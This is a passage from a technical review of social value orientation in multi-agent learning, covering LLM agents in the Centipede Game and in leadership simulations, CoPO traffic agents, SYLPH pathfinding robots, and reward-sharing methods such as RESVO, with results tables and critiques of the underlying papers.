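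With MAMQL, an earlier method that had an error of 0.450, raising the AI partner's λ didn't improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse. An agent that is wrong about what its co-player wants does more damage the more it tries to help. A weighted-sum reward avoids this problem in training because the system knows everyone's reward, but an agent that has to infer its co-player's reward can still make this mistake.

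These games were small enough to list every state, and the method had access to the rules for how states change. *Role Play* handles larger games, but it observes only one co-player, with only one partner. It could create some of the missing variety by changing its own behaviour, since a co-player's responses to a generous partner and a greedy one can together reveal more than either response alone.

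### Assigning an orientation by prompt

Once trained, the *Role Play* policy takes an orientation as an input, much as a language model takes instructions in a prompt. The policy learned how to act on each orientation from the reward that accompanied that role in training, whereas a language model has to rely on what its training text implies about how prosocial or selfish people behave.

Saponara and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing language models with people who had played two versions of the Centipede Game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn for six turns. A player who takes it gets 75% and the other gets 25%. If nobody takes it, both get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Each prompt gave the model one person's slider choices, the resulting angle and its category, and told it to act accordingly. The researchers used 56 different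 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among people.

The weighted-sum form gives a rough idea of what the models should do. A player who takes the pot on the first turn gets 30 points, and the co-player gets 10. If the player passes and the co-player takes the pot on the next turn, the player gets 20 and the co-player gets 60. Passing therefore loses the player 10 points and gains the co-player 50, so it is worthwhile even then if the player's angle is above 11.3°. This threshold rises as the pot grows, to 23.2° on the second turn, 29.1° on the third, 32.5° on the fourth and 34.7° on the fifth.

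The models mostly followed this pattern. They took the pot less often with prosocial profiles. They also took it more often later in the game, except on the fourth turn and on the last turn of the version with equal shares. In the other version, passing on the last turn leaves both players with nothing, so taking the pot is also the right choice for a prosocial player. On that turn, more prosocial profiles made the models slightly more likely to take it.

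Adding the profiles reduced the gap between the models' choices and people's by an average of 25% in the version that ends with nothing and 36% in the version that ends with equal shares. But the models had started far from human behaviour, and in the first version, a program that took the pot at random half the time was still closer to people than six of the eight models were. The best match in the second version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had mostly failed a comprehension test about the rules, so a model can produce a humanlike distribution of choices without understanding the game well.

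Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, gave social value orientations to leaders. Groups of language-model agents harvested a shared resource for up to six rounds, and the resource partly grew back after each round. Leaders proposed a policy for the round, and in some groups the other agents voted on which leader to follow. The researchers drew each leader's angle from a range, such as 22.45° to 57.15° for a prosocial leader. Most of the range boundaries come from the slider measure, but the altruistic range extends to 90° and the competitive range to −45°, both outside the scores the slider measure can produce.

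Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. The table shows averages for groups of eight GPT-4o agents whose prompts encouraged honesty. With a full stock and average regrowth, each agent could sustainably take 6.25 units per round.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived | Leader's own harvest per round |
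|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | Varies |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | None |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 34.7 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections. Elected leaders still did better than fixed leaders on average, because the average for fixed leaders includes competitive and individualistic ones, while voters generally preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates. Competitive candidates often got no votes. Elections therefore mainly protect a group from a bad leader when it can't see its leaders' orientations. The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret because those groups also had no agents with an assigned orientation. Some of the improvement over leaderless groups may come from having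 prosocial agents in the group, whether or not they lead it.

A prosocial leader isn't best in every game. Faulkner and colleagues note that less altruistic leaders were better for survival in the Port of Mars experiments, possibly because they pressed others to contribute to the shared system. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, the player at −15° put about 3 units of time per round into the system's health, compared with 7 for the player at 60°. A competitive leader could do more harm in a harvesting game, where it can use up much of the resource alone.

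The Port of Mars players with high angles also ended up with the fewest points, because they shared a group with selfish players. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) found that prosocial agents did better than selfish ones when all the agents in a trading simulation had the same orientation. Prosocial agents usually delivered what they had promised and ended with resources worth 343 on average, while selfish agents often delivered less than agreed and ended with 300.

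## Learning the angle in traffic and pathfinding

In most of the systems described so far, a designer sets each agent's SVO angle. The right angle is hard to guess in traffic, because a car will cause crashes if it never gives way and may never get through a busy junction if it always does. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) note that most reinforcement learning for self-driving cars deals with one vehicle at a time, which leads to self-centred and possibly aggressive driving.

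### A merging car with a fixed angle

Earlier researchers used the ring to estimate human drivers' intentions and to vary how a self-driving car treats pedestrians. In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) used it to train a single car to merge onto a simulated two-lane highway. The other vehicles follow a standard driving model and have no rewards of their own, so Poots had to write one for them. This reward rises with the size of the gap the merging car picks, and falls if the car merges off-centre or more slowly than the vehicle behind. The merging car's own reward rises with its speed but falls if the car is faster than the vehicle ahead.

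The table shows the results of 100 merges at each angle. A conflict means that at least one driver braked hard.

| Result | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges far from the centre of the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average merging speed (m/s) | 21.4 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

The selfish car tended to pull out in front of faster traffic. The altruistic car often came up too fast behind the vehicle ahead, and in four of its seven conflicts it had to brake hard. The car at 45° did best, although the difference between its 2 conflicts and the altruistic car's 7 could be due to chance in samples of this size. A designer can't tell from three angles whether 30° or 60° would be better.

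### Rewards from nearby cars

*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* introduces CoPO, a method that learns the angles during training. Every car in the simulation is a learning agent, and all the cars run the same network. Each car gets a reward for progress towards its destination and a bonus or penalty when its trip ends. New cars replace those that arrive or crash, so a car's co-players keep changing, and most are too far away to matter. CoPO therefore uses the weighted-sum form but replaces the others' average reward with a neighbourhood reward, the average over all cars within 10 metres. The researchers call the angle, φ, the local coordination factor. It ranges from −90° (sadistic) through 0° (egoistic) to 90° (altruistic).

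The neighbourhood as printed includes the car itself, which changes what these names mean. With three other cars in range, a car at 90° gives a quarter of its weight to each of the four rewards, including its own, so it maximises the neighbourhood's total and is not a pure altruist. A car at −90° with no other car in range would lose reward by making progress.

### How training changes the angles

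Training relies on advantages. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent could expect in that situation. CoPO estimates one advantage for the car's own reward and another for the neighbourhood reward, then combines them:

combined advantage = cos φ × own advantage + sin φ × neighbourhood advantage

Suppose a car slows down to let another in, and its own advantage is −1 while the neighbourhood advantage is 2. At 0° the combined advantage is −1, so training makes yielding less likely. At 45° it is 0.71, so training makes yielding more likely. The combined advantage changes sign at 26.6°, where tan φ = 1/2.

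Each car draws its angle from a bell curve when it enters and keeps it for the whole trip. The curve starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and training adjusts both. Each round has two stages:

1. The system updates the driving policy using the combined advantage.
2. It estimates whether a slightly different bell curve would have led to a policy that earned more for all the cars on the road, and shifts the curve in that direction.

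The second stage uses a third advantage, based on the average reward across all cars present. The system compares the change in policy that would raise this average with the change that a higher angle would have caused. If the two changes point in the same direction, the mean angle increases. Near 0°, a small increase in the angle adds some of the neighbourhood advantage and removes almost none of the car's own advantage, so the mean starts to rise if helping the neighbours also helps traffic as a whole.

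The researchers also tried training the cars directly on the average reward of all cars, and no car reached its destination. They suggest that a car can't learn how its own actions affect such a broad average. CoPO uses that average only to adjust two numbers, the mean and spread of the angles.

### Results in five driving scenes

The scenes were a roundabout, an intersection without traffic lights, a tollgate, a bottleneck and a parking lot, each starting with 10 to 40 cars. The researchers ran each method eight times. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

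| Training method | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPO | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Own reward | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Own reward, with nearby cars' states and actions in the value estimates | 64.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| Own reward, with traffic added in phases | 65.5 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 60.6 |
| Angles drawn from a fixed curve around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
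| Neighbourhood reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |

CoPO had the highest success rate in every scene. Its lead over purely selfish cars was largest at the intersection, at 18.5 percentage points, because selfish cars tended to rush into the middle and jam it. Its lead was smallest at the roundabout, at 2.9 points, which was less than the variation between training runs. Even with CoPO, about a third of the cars in the parking lot failed to reach their destinations. The researchers measured safety by the number of critical failures, such as crashes, per episode. They report a substantial improvement with CoPO but plot it on a relative scale, without crash counts.

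The mean angle gradually rose from 0° during training, at different speeds in different scenes, while the spread shrank. The researchers describe this trend without giving final values. They conclude that reducing the variation between cars can raise the whole group's reward.

The fixed curve stayed centred on selfishness, so the comparison with it doesn't show that learned angles beat well-chosen ones. In an earlier trial at a simplified roundabout, the researchers trained cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, then tested them with the same angle for every car. The success rate peaked at a particular angle, so a designer could have found a good value by searching. CoPO saves the designer this search, but it may not do better than the best fixed angle.

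Cars trained with CoPO also coped better with unfamiliar drivers in most scenes. When simple rule-based drivers took over a quarter of the cars at the tollgate, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6% with selfish training but only from 86.1% to 85.7% with CoPO. The parking lot was an exception, where the success rate with rule-based drivers in three quarters of the cars was 38.5% with CoPO and 49.7% with selfish training.

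The trained cars yielded, queued and reversed to make room, but they also cut in front of one another. A car with a given angle can therefore behave in different ways, because its policy also responds to the surrounding traffic.

### Why identical robots get stuck

A shared angle can be a problem when two agents meet head-on. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) studies robots on a grid, such as those in a warehouse. Each robot must reach its own goal, and two robots can't enter the same square or swap squares.

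Designers often run the same network on every robot so that they can add robots without training new networks. Suppose two of these robots meet in a corridor one square wide. Their observations mirror each other, so they tend to make the same move. If both advance, they block each other. If both back out, they find the corridor clear, enter it again and meet in the middle. One robot has to back out to let the other through, but a selfish robot has no reason to yield.

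### Choosing an angle for each conflict

SYLPH, a system by He and colleagues, lets robots choose different angles as their situations change. Each robot first picks a partner, the robot most likely to get in its way. To find it, the system plans every robot's shortest path as if the others weren't there, then looks for squares that two paths cross in different directions. Each such square adds 0.95ᵃ + 0.95ᵇ to the pair's conflict score, where a and b are the numbers of steps the two robots need to reach it. A square 2 steps from one robot and 4 from the other adds 1.72, while one 20 and 22 steps away adds 0.68.

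The robot keeps its partner until their paths no longer conflict. He et al. use a single partner instead of a neighbourhood average because the average would include robots uninvolved in the conflict.

The upper level then chooses one of five angles between 0° and 45°, and the lower level uses this angle as an input when choosing a move. Each robot also receives the angles of the robots it is linked to through partnerships. The upper level's reward is proportional to the sum of the pair's rewards, so it favours angles that help both robots. The lower level's reward is a weighted sum of the robot's own reward and its partner's. He and colleagues exclude angles above 45° because each robot still has to reach its own goal.

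However, the printed training rule swaps the two signals. The lower level learns from the advantage in the pair's total, and the upper level learns from the advantage in the weighted sum. Training therefore pushes all robots toward moves that are good for the pair, whatever their angles. The angle probably matters more for indicating which robot should give way than as a preference.

A tie-breaking rule strengthens this signal. When two robots are about to collide, the system checks the one with the higher angle first, makes it wait and penalises it 2 points. This gives robots with high angles a reason to keep out of the way and lets those with low angles go ahead. If both angles are the same, the rule as printed penalises neither robot and leaves the tie unresolved.

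The weighted sum also creates an unintended incentive, because a robot can sometimes shrink its own penalty by choosing a higher angle, without helping anyone. He et al. present a proof that the sum can never rise as the angle goes from 0° to 45°, because no reward in their game is positive. They conclude that a robot with no conflict will choose to be selfish. But the proof fails when the partner is already at its goal and gets 0. A robot with a penalty of −2 then has a weighted sum of −2 at 0° and −1.41 at 45°.

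### What the changing angles achieved

In one test, two robots had to swap ends of a narrow corridor. Four fifths of the maps had recesses where a robot could pull in, and the rest were I-shaped. Both robots reached their goals with SYLPH, compared with an average of about 1.7 out of 2 with a selfish system. He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to one robot failing on every I-shaped map, but that alone would give an average of 1.8, so the selfish robots must have failed in other cases too.

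The researchers also added the parts of SYLPH one at a time and tested each version with eight robots. The table shows the results in mazes, where long corridors make conflicts common.

| Version | Robots that reached their goals | Blocking incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish system | 92.3% | 27.2 |
| With a new network design | 94.5% | 14.5 |
| With partners and angles as well | 98.0% | 1.7 |
| With tie-breaking by angle as well | 99.7% | 0.5 |

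Introducing partners and angles together removed most of the remaining blocking, but this step also added communication between robots, so the angles may not account for all of the improvement. Varying the angles at random was not enough to match SYLPH. Robots that drew a random angle for each episode or each partner did significantly worse on all three types of map, and training failed to converge when they drew a new angle at every step.

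On larger maps with up to 300 robots, SYLPH outperformed two other learned planners. It did not match LNS2, a conventional planner that starts with paths for all the robots and repeatedly repairs those that collide.

### Complementary angles at a crossing

People face a similar problem in the crossing encounters that Yang and colleagues recorded. When coordination went well, the two players' angles added up to about 90°. The 96 participants played in groups of three. In each trial, two members of the group met each other and the third met a rule-based program. Participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. Each encounter lasted about six seconds.

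Each player started with 50 points, lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. After a collision, the driver scored −100 and the pedestrian −150.

Suppose two players are on a collision course, and if either brakes for one second, the other can pass. If only one brakes, that player scores 33 and the other scores 100, for a total of 133. If both brake for a second, they lose 17 points each and still have to decide who goes first. If neither brakes, their combined score is −250.

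A player at 45° weights both players' scores equally, so it has no preference between going first, where it scores 100 and the other scores 33, and going second, where the scores are reversed. A player at 30° prefers to go first and one at 60° prefers to let the other go first, so a pair with these two angles agrees on the order.

Yang and colleagues calculated the angles from the players' motion, not their scores. After doubling the pedestrian's speeds to put both players on the same scale, their formulas reduce to

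tan(angle) = exp(other's average speed − own average speed − own current speed + typical speed)

A player who has covered less ground than the other, or is now moving slowly, gets a higher angle. A frightened pedestrian can therefore get the same angle as a generous one, since both slow down.

Two angles add to 90° when their tangents multiply to 1. The players' average speeds cancel in this product, so the sum is 90° exactly when their current speeds average to the typical speed. The table gives examples for players with the same average speed so far, on the common scale.

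| Current speeds | Angles | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 m/s above typical, the other 1 m/s below | 20.2° and 69.8° | 90° |
| Both typical | 45° and 45° | 90° |
| Both 1 m/s above typical | 20.2° and 20.2° | 40.4° |
| Both 1 m/s below typical | 69.8° and 69.8° | 139.6° |

Players in the second row may be about to crash even though their angles sum to 90°. In successful encounters, the player who started closer or faster tended to go first. When conditions were equal, the vehicle, which had less to lose in a collision, went first more often. When Yang and colleagues paired artificial agents with copies of themselves, the agents that ignored such advantages scored lower. These agents had the same difficulty as identical robots in a corridor.

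The researchers also trained two reinforcement learning agents. The first learned from a reward based on its own score. The second also received a penalty that grew as the sum of the two angles moved away from 90°, which resembles a target-angle penalty for a pair. With the second agent, the sum settled around 90° instead of 75°, and the estimated collision probability was about 5% instead of 15%. But its reward also included the pair's total score, a penalty for uncertain outcomes and a larger penalty for collision risk, so the 90° target may explain only part of the improvement.

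### How long an agent should keep its angle

A fixed role is the easiest for co-players to learn, because what they observe in one encounter still applies in the next. But when two agents with the same role meet, their roles don't determine who goes first, so both may wait if they are altruists or both may go if they are selfish.

CoPO learns a suitable range of angles during training, and each car keeps the same angle for a whole trip. Its designers decided against choosing a new angle at every step because they expected this to make the training signal too noisy. As the learned range narrows, however, the cars become more alike, so differences in angle help less in deciding which car should yield. The range also depends on the traffic in which the cars trained.

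Choosing an angle for each conflict lets the same robot yield to one partner and go ahead of another, but it makes the robot's past behaviour a poorer guide to its next move. SYLPH reduces this problem by sharing the robots' current angles, whereas a pedestrian has to infer a car's angle from its motion. If the angle changes halfway through an encounter, the pedestrian may act on an outdated guess.

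He and colleagues therefore discourage changes in angle when they would be most disruptive. During training, an extra loss pulls a robot's angle towards its previous value, more strongly the more the robot's path conflicts with its partner's. They name more stable choices as a goal for future work, partly to make robots easier for people to predict. The rule-based program in Yang and colleagues' experiment goes further. On the approach, it adjusts its speed towards a target angle of 30°, 45° or 60°, but once both players are close to the crossing point, it decides whether to go or yield and keeps to that decision.

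## Roles that emerge when agents share reward

The weighted-sum form needs every co-player's reward as an input. That is easy when one designer runs all the agents in a simulation, but separate owners may not want to reveal what they reward their agents for. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, who have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another.

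Rewards that everyone can see may still not share a common scale. Suppose one designer gives an agent 1 point per apple and another designer gives a second agent 2 points per apple. If the first agent has an SVO angle of 45°, it values each apple the second agent eats as much as two of its own, as if both agents earned the same points per apple and its angle were 63.4°.

### Passing reward to co-players

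*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes RESVO, a system in which each agent learns what share of its reward to pass to each co-player. The weights an agent places on its co-players' rewards are therefore set by those co-players, rather than by an angle of its own. The shares an agent receives, including the share it keeps of its own reward, form its role, which is an input to its policy.

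In their three-agent example, agent 1 keeps 0.6 of its own reward and receives 0.2 of each co-player's:

shaped reward of agent 1 = 0.6 × own reward + 0.2 × reward of agent 2 + 0.2 × reward of agent 3

Suppose an agent with the role (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) cleans the river and eats nothing while the other two agents eat 10 and 5 apples. Its shaped reward is 2 + 1 = 3. If it stays in the orchard instead, and apples run so short that everyone eats 2, its shaped reward is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2. Cleaning is the better choice under the shaped reward, although the agent's extrinsic reward is 0 for cleaning and 2 for staying.

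The role (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) puts a weight of 0.6 on the agent's own reward and 0.4 on the average of the others' rewards, which is an SVO angle of 33.7°. The role (0.6, 0.4, 0) has the same total weights but puts all of the 0.4 on agent 2's reward, which a single angle can't express.

Training alternates between updating the agents' policies and updating their reward shares. The agents play, and each updates its policy using its shaped reward. They play again with the new policies, and each adjusts its shares to raise its own extrinsic reward. An apple eater learns to share reward with a cleaner because doing so leads to more apples for the eater.

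This method of learning comes from LIO, a system that Yang, Li and colleagues designed in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). They argue that an ordinary "give reward" action would be hard to learn because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. LIO instead calculates how a gift changes the recipient's next policy update, and how that update changes the giver's reward.

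LIO agents can give rewards of any size the system allows, regardless of what they have earned. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did much worse when all its payoffs were scaled up and nothing else changed. RESVO is less exposed to this problem because its agents give away a share of their reward, such as a fifth, and that amount grows with the reward.

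The shares a RESVO agent assigns, including its own, don't have to add up to 1. It can keep 0.8 of an apple's value and pass 0.5 to each of two cleaners, for a total of 1.8. Li and colleagues allow this because several agents may have helped to produce one apple. But training then creates reward that the game never gave out, so agents with different owners could not settle these shares with real payments, unlike in the fixed-share reward exchange described earlier.

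RESVO's protection of private rewards is also incomplete. Li and colleagues state that a recipient sees only the portion it gets and cannot access the share. But the recipient's policy takes the shares as input, so an agent that receives 2 points from a co-player at a share of 0.2 can work out that the co-player earned 10.

### Limiting the number of roles

With ten agents, each role contains ten shares, and nothing described so far makes the agents settle into a few distinct jobs. RESVO therefore stacks the roles into a matrix, one row per agent, and penalises the agents if the matrix's rank exceeds a chosen number k. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. At rank 1, all roles are multiples of one another, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The penalty is based on the distance between the role matrix and the closest matrix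 of rank k.

Li and colleagues treat k as the ideal number of roles, but rank does not always equal the number of roles. For example, the three different roles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) form a matrix of rank 2. The limit on rank also discourages pure selfishness. If three agents keep everything they earn, their matrix has rank 3, whereas it has rank 1 if they all share equally.

Roles could still change from one step to the next, because the shares depend on what each agent sees and what the others do. To keep roles stable, RESVO adds a term based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A second network predicts an agent's current role from its past observations and actions, and training favours shares that make the prediction accurate. This discourages role changes unrelated to the agent's past behaviour, because they are hard to predict.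 The policy also takes several recent roles as input instead of only the latest one.

### Who specialised in what

Li and colleagues compared RESVO with LIO and three other systems. ROMA learns specialised roles but passes no reward between agents. LToS (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*) learns reward shares that raise the agents' total reward. D3C (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) starts with nearly selfish agents and changes an agent's reward shares when that agent's results get worse.

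In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. With fixed social value orientation angles, cooperation would be the dominant strategy above 26.6°. In the three-player Escape Room, two agents must pull the lever so that the third can leave through the door.

| System | Prisoner's Dilemma | Escape Room | Cleanup with two agents |
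|---|---|---|---|
| RESVO | Lasting cooperation | One agent always took the door and two the lever | One cleaned and one ate |
| LIO | Cooperation with some lapses | All three kept changing jobs | One ate and one cleaned, less steadily |
| D3C | Cooperation that broke down | One always pulled the lever and two changed jobs | Almost no cleaning |
| LToS | Cooperation that broke down | Often too few at the lever | Almost no cleaning |
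| ROMA | Cooperation that broke down | Not tested | Not tested |

RESVO also learned Escape Room fastest, while D3C and LIO needed about four times as much experience. In Cleanup with ten agents, it earned about twice as much reward as LIO over ten training runs. Li and colleagues argue that fixed jobs help most when several agents do the same job, because they can get used to working together.

Adding the role mechanism to LToS and D3C improved both in ten-agent Cleanup, which is the best evidence for the mechanism. The addition combined the rank limit, the mutual-information term and the role input, so the comparison doesn't show which part helped. The role input probably isn't the whole explanation, since the original LToS policy already took the received shares as input.

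RESVO did well with the limit k set to 2, 3 or 4 and much worse with k set to 1 or 9. All ten agents learned similar roles when k was 1, while the roles looked random and some agents did no useful work when k was 9.

D3C's failure in Cleanup may be specific to this test. In Gemp and colleagues' own experiments with five agents, D3C agents took turns cleaning and eating, and all of them earned some reward. In the same experiments, agents trained to maximise total reward always split into three eaters and two cleaners.

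### Why sharing faded

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room, RESVO agents shared a lot of reward early in training and almost none once they cooperated. Agents in the other reward-sharing systems kept sharing, which Li and colleagues think acted as noise and disrupted policies that were already good.

It is less clear why cooperation lasted without shared reward. With no sharing, defecting again earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, and an agent at the lever loses a point and gets nothing in return. The shares may have worked as a threat, because they depend on the co-players' actions, so an agent can pass nothing to a cooperator and still pass part of its loss to a defector. Or the agents may have stopped exploring, since the training settings reduce random actions over time. Forcing one agent to defect after training could help separate these explanations.

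In two-agent Cleanup, the eater kept sharing reward with the cleaner, which earned none of its own and so had none to share in return. With LIO, where the reward an agent gives doesn't depend on what it earns, the cleaner also gave reward to the eater.

In Escape Room, the agents at the lever gave reward to the agent at the door, even though it was already earning 10 points. Li and colleagues suggest that these early transfers fixed one agent in the door role, after which the other two settled at the lever.

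### Negative shares

As with reward exchange, shares between 0 and 1 can't produce a negative angle, so they rule out competitors and sadists. Gemp and colleagues chose non-negative shares for D3C to keep agents from learning to work against one another.

Li and colleagues also describe their shares as lying between 0 and 1, but their implementation details allow values from −3 to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from −2 to 2 in the other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can reward another only with a negative share, because no payoff is above zero. For example, a player that has lost 1 point must pass on a share of −1 to give its co-player a point.

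If that share stayed at −1, the co-player would become a competitor, getting −1 + 1 = 0 from mutual cooperation and 0 + 3 = 3 from defecting alone. So the share has to depend on the co-player's action. If it is −1 after the co-player cooperates and 1 after it defects, then against a cooperator the co-player gets 0 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. This is a form of reciprocity, which agents with fixed angles had little reason to learn.

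The printed proof that two RESVO agents learn to cooperate has this condition wrong because of a mistake in calculating how the shares affect the policy update. In its worked example, the share passed to a defector falls to −10, so defecting against a cooperator would earn a player 30 points, compared with 0 for mutual cooperation. When the mistake is corrected, that share rises instead, and the same steps push both players towards cooperation.

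### Judging others by one's own reward

RESVO agents still have to pass rewards to one another. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a method that needs no information about co-players' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation. It then applies this model to a co-player's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the co-player's place. For example, an agent that once earned 10 points by leaving through the open door will estimate that a co-player at the open door also receives 10.

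An agent that only cleans could forget how much reward an apple gives, so the system keeps retraining the agent's model on past steps that brought a reward. For the first 20,000 steps, the agent builds this model and learns only from its own reward.

One version uses the estimates in a social term added to the agent's reward, as in the weighted-sum form. The other leaves the reward unchanged and combines advantages in the policy update, much as CoPO does, except that the agent estimates its co-players' advantages by its own standards.

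Mohamed and colleagues tested an SVO angle, inequity aversion and benevolence, the simpler preference that adds a multiple of the others' outcomes to the agent's own. The table gives collective returns averaged over eight training runs, with five agents in Escape Room and Cleanup and seven in Harvest. For Cleanup, it also gives the lowest-scoring agent's return.

| Preference | Others' rewards | Escape Room (best 17) | Cleanup | Poorest in Cleanup | Harvest |
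|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Benevolence | True | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Benevolence | Estimated | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
| SVO angle | True | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 |
| SVO angle | Estimated | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

The estimated rows for benevolence and the SVO angle use the version that changes the policy update. For inequity aversion, the estimates and the forecast of later earnings described above both go into the reward.

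Agents could cooperate in all three games using estimated rewards, but not with every preference. The SVO angle depended most on true rewards, and with them it gave the highest return in Harvest. The estimates were also weakest in Harvest, partly because the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned.

The estimates alone don't explain the better results for the poorest agents in Cleanup. When Mohamed and colleagues put the same estimates into the reward, benevolent agents and those with an SVO angle split into eaters and cleaners, much as they did with true rewards. Changing the policy update reduced the split, though the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning.

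Estimated benevolence works poorly in large groups because it averages over all co-players, so each one counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room, it reached 69% of the best possible return with ten agents but 0% with twelve. It worked better under the restricted view that had made cooperation collapse among inequity-averse agents, still producing about 1,280 apples in Cleanup.

The method works most directly when the same events reward every agent equally. To test it without this condition, the researchers made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five Cleanup agents and 1 point to the rest. Returns were still more equal when agents used estimated rewards than when they used true ones. But the agents that could see the true values didn't act on the difference either, so the test can't show whether judging others by one's own values leads to mistakes.

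### Assigned and emergent roles

An SVO angle is easy to interpret because it sets a single trade-off between an agent's own reward and the others' average. A RESVO role is a list of reward shares that can change at every step. In Escape Room and Cleanup, the policy uses the lists from several steps at once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can no longer assign an agent to a named orientation. They instead describe each agent by what it does and which agents it gives reward to.

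Angles also give the designer more control. A designer who wants a competitive training partner can set −45°, and *Role Play* lets a user choose among eight roles after training. With RESVO, the designer chooses the approximate number of roles, which requires some knowledge of the task, but doesn't define the roles or assign them to agents. Systems that learn their angles, such as CoPO in traffic, give up some of this control, but people can still interpret the angles.

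An advantage of dividing labour through emergent roles is that nobody has to work out beforehand which angle makes a good cleaner. Agents with the same angle can also specialise, as the altruists in Cleanup did, but the angle doesn't determine which of them will clean. A group can also divide its work without individual shares. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes one policy, trained on collective reward, that assigns copies of itself to different jobs. During training on software tasks, the proportion of building jobs fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the proportions of lead and checking jobs rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points.

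Stable specialisation can be unfair, whatever produces it. Li and colleagues note that fixed roles may leave some agents with much less reward than others. Mohamed and colleagues tried to make agents take turns in Escape Room. Each agent kept a record of everyone's estimated returns, and an agent's gains counted for less if it had been ahead. With inequity aversion and five agents, the poorest agent earned 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. They chose almost independently, and exactly three of them went to the lever on the first step only about 18% of the time.

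The systems also differ in what training has to know about the other agents:

| System | Co-players' rewards | Other information about co-players |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum form | All of them | None |
| D3C | All of them, broadcast to everyone | The shares they pass on |
| LToS | The portions that neighbours pass on | The shares they pass on |
| RESVO | The portions that co-players pass on | Their actions, the shares they pass on and how they learn |
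| Self-referenced preferences | None | Their observations and actions |

The self-referenced method doesn't require access to co-players' rewards, but during training every agent receives a record of what each co-player saw and did. A car manufacturer that won't disclose its reward function may be just as unwilling to share its cars' camera footage.
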